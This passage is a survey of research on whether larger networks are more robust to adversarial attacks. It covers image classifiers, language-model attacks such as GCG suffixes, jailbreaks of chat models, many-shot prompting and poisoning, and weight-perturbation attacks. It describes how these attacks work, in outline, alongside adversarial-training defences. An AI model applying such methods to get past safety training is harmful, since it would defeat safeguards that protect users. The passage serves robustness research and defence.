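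In contrast to the two agreeing cases, Wu and colleagues found that wider networks had steeper slopes after TRADES training at the same λ. They measured slopes differently, along the path of an attack, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. But the contrast suggests that the effect of width on sensitivity depends on the training objective.

### Capacity in adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues argued that adversarial training needs larger networks than ordinary training, and their MNIST results are consistent with this. Networks below about 200,000 parameters had 10% robust accuracy, roughly what a network gets by giving every digit the same label.

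Huang and colleagues (2021), however, found that reducing capacity in the last stage of an adversarially trained network can make it more robust. A standard Wide ResNet has three stages, each with twice as many filters per layer as the one before. The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width, so the last stage holds roughly three quarters of the network's weights. Reducing its capacity therefore removes many parameters, which makes this finding among the better evidence that some extra parameters reduce robustness.

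However, Huang and colleagues also found that, for a fixed number of parameters, some ways of distributing depth and width are more robust than others. A badly shaped large network can therefore be less robust than a well-shaped smaller one, even if extra parameters usually help. Training settings can have a similar effect, as they did when Wu and colleagues trained networks with too small a λ.

### Size, data and computing power

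Since 2023, researchers have adversarially trained large sets of networks to see how robustness changes with size. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) varied the size of CIFAR-10 networks along with the loss, the number of attack steps and the use of synthetic images. It found that robustness grew more slowly than network size, and argued that researchers should look beyond larger models.

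A more detailed study is *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues. They trained Wide ResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. With rare exceptions, a network saw each image only once, so robust overfitting had little chance to develop. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it is

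loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first term is the extra loss from having too small a network, the second is the extra loss from having too few images, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become.

The formula assumes that more parameters never hurt, so the fitted curve can't show harm. But the formula would have fitted badly if larger networks had been less robust, and it predicted the loss accurately even for image generators left out of the fit. Bartoldson and colleagues kept the weight on stability in TRADES at 5 for every network size. Wu and colleagues found that wider networks generally need a higher weight, so these results may understate the benefit of size.

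According to the fit, a researcher with ten times as much computing power should make the network about 3 times as large and the training set about 3.3 times as large. When the synthetic images are crude, more of the extra computing power should go into enlarging the network, because additional images improve it less.

Wang and colleagues set the previous record on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with a 267-million-parameter network that reached 70.7% on CIFAR-10. That network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same amount of computation, a network of 79 million parameters reached 71.6%. Each of its training steps took less computation, so it could train on more images, which is why it was more robust than the larger network.

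With a larger budget, Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a deeper network on 500 million samples. It reached 73.7%, the robustness record in 2024. It was larger than any network used to fit the formula, with about 365 million parameters if its size follows the pattern of the others. But it led the 79-million-parameter network by only about two points, and it had much more training as well as more parameters.

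The formula implies that robust accuracy will level off at around 90%, and the test itself may be part of the reason. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the record network. Assuming they would have recognised all the others, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Adding parameters cannot fix such images. The agreement between the two figures is suggestive, but the human figure comes from three people, and the other comes from extrapolating the formula far beyond the networks the team trained. The team estimates that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record network.

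Similar limits appear when robustness is measured by proof, so that failed attacks can't inflate the score. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* measured certified accuracy, which counts only images whose predictions can be proved safe. It found that more data eventually stops helping unless the network grows. With a fixed dataset, extra training also brought diminishing gains in certified accuracy.

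### Language models without adversarial training

Language models come in a much wider range of sizes than these image networks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested two families, mostly on yes-or-no tasks such as deciding whether an email is spam. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and had all trained on the same text. The Qwen2.5 models ranged from 500 million to 14 billion. Howe and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples of a task.

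Even the smallest Pythia model had 380 parameters for each fine-tuning example, and the largest had 580,000. Every model was therefore over-parametrised for the fine-tuning task, in the sense of having more parameters than examples. If surplus parameters reliably made models easier to attack, the effect should be visible across a 1,500-fold increase.

The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of the text. It uses gradients to shortlist replacements for single tokens, keeps the best one and repeats, much as PGD does with pixels. The added tokens don't change whether an email is spam. Howe and colleagues counted only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, so a large model could not score better just by making fewer mistakes on unattacked text.

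The effect of size depended on the task. For film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. For spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to say which of two words is longer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on a task about harmful answers, but not on spam.

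Chance explains some of this unevenness. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, the project's first version, reports tests on Pythia models fine-tuned from several points in the last 3% of their original training. Models of the same size differed widely in robustness, although they were about equally good at the task. This variation, together with variation between random seeds, could outweigh the effect of doubling the model's size, and sometimes of increasing it tenfold. A study that compares two or three models could therefore find a trend in either direction by chance.

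In one test, Howe and colleagues used GCG to try to make chat versions of Qwen2.5 answer harmful questions that the models had refused before the attack. The success rate fell steadily as model size increased. The models had already undergone safety training, and the researchers suspect that the larger ones had learned more from it.

### Language models with adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially in rounds. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size.

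Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so they learned more from each attacked example. But each round takes more computation on a larger model, and the small models reached the same level with less computation overall. A larger model would benefit a developer whose attacked examples are scarce because they come from human testers, but might not benefit one who is short of computing power.

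Adversarial training also did not widen the gap between large and small models. Where large models started out more robust, they stayed ahead, but both sizes improved in proportion.

Larger models did better against one kind of attack they had not seen in training. The models had trained only on attacks that add tokens at the end of a text. When the attacker inserted the tokens nine tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, adversarial training did not reliably protect models of any size.

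The evidence on other unfamiliar attacks is less consistent. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* reports that training on random tokens protected only the larger models against GCG. The later version reports that the small models gained more: the attack's success rate against them fell from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues suggest that the large models were already past the stage where such simple training helps.

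### The attacker's costs and the defender's

A larger model can take more computation to attack without being more robust, because the attacker has to run the model at every step and each run takes more. Counting steps instead of computation removes this effect. Larger Pythia models took more steps to fool, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number, so much of the larger Qwen2.5 models' apparent protection came from the extra computation needed to run them.

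*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model comply with a request it should refuse. It compared chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 500 million, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Attacking larger models took more computation, but robustness did not necessarily improve to match.

Larger models also require more compute from the defender. On the spam task, Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender uses more for adversarial training. At every model size, when the defender's compute doubled, the attacker needed less than twice as much to maintain that rate. If the attacker's compute grew with the square root of the defender's, for example, each doubling by the defender would require only 41% more from the attacker. For a model of fixed size, the attacker therefore needs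 a smaller fraction of the defender's compute as adversarial training increases.

Larger models shifted this balance towards the defender. They started from a better position, and if the trend continues, attacking a large enough model could take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates from one kind of defence, and it compares compute that the defender uses once, during training, with compute that the attacker uses again for each text.

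Larger models can also be open to new kinds of attack. Howe and colleagues cite work by Anil and colleagues on attacks that fill a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour for the model to imitate. These attacks often work better on larger models that accept longer prompts. They exploit the model's ability to learn, as does poisoning, where larger models sometimes learn a planted behaviour faster. This is therefore weak evidence that surplus parameters are the cause.

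### Attacks on the weights

An attacker who can edit a model's file can change any of its parameters. Yu, Wang and Gao (2022), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, looked for small parameter changes that destroy robustness but leave natural accuracy almost intact, so the owner would notice nothing in an ordinary test.

One study used gradient descent to find changes to the weights of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. When each weight could move by up to 10% of its size, the robust accuracy of a ResNet56 under PGD at 8/255 fell from 49% to 1%, while natural accuracy rose from 83% to 87%. Random changes of the same size lowered robust accuracy by only three percentage points.

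Yu and colleagues then made a VGG19 deeper or wider before attacking it. The next table gives robust accuracy before and after the attack, for two limits on how far each weight could move.

| Network | Before | Weights moved by up to 2% | Weights moved by up to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VGG19 | 45% | 38% | 30% |
| 8 more layers | 47% | 37% | 32% |
| 16 more layers | 44% | 35% | 27% |
| 24 more layers | 43% | 30% | 20% |
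| 32 more layers | 44% | 28% | 19% |
| 1.25 times as wide | 42% | 37% | 29% |
| 1.5 times as wide | 41% | 36% | 30% |
| Twice as wide | 44% | 39% | 31% |
| 2.5 times as wide | 44% | 35% | 30% |

Making the network 2.5 times as wide gave most layers about six times as many weights but barely increased the damage from the attack. Adding 32 layers made the attack much more damaging. A small change in one layer passes through all the later ones, so such changes can build up more in a deeper network. The number of parameters is therefore a poor predictor of this vulnerability. Natural accuracy also fell more in the deepest network, from 76% to 71% in the 4% attack, so its owner would be somewhat more likely to notice the attack.

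Yu and colleagues' theorem for networks with one hidden layer seems to support the opposite conclusion, because it guarantees that the attack works if the layer is wide enough. The attacker chooses a direction in which the ordinary image has no component and adds a small multiple of it to the incoming weights of every neuron, with signs chosen so that all the neurons push the scores towards the same wrong class. The output for the ordinary image does not change, but a small step in the chosen direction now changes every neuron slightly, and the total effect grows with the number of neurons. This is the leftover-weight mechanism, except that the weights come from the attacker instead of the random initialisation.

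The theorem requires the number of hidden neurons to exceed

2A / ( c · η · min{ εγ(n − 1), b } )

where A limits the gap between any two scores near the image, η is the share of neurons that are active, b is the least activation among them, ε is the budget for changing the input, γ is the most any weight may change, and n is the number of input coordinates. The remaining quantity, c, is the smallest difference between two classes' output weights at any neuron. The proof treats c as fixed, but a minimum over more neurons tends to be smaller, and wider layers usually start with smaller output weights. The required width can therefore keep rising as the network widens, and a real network may never reach it.

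Yu and colleagues suggest redundancy in much of the extra width as an explanation for the VGG19 results. Neurons that largely duplicate one another add few new directions for the attack to search.
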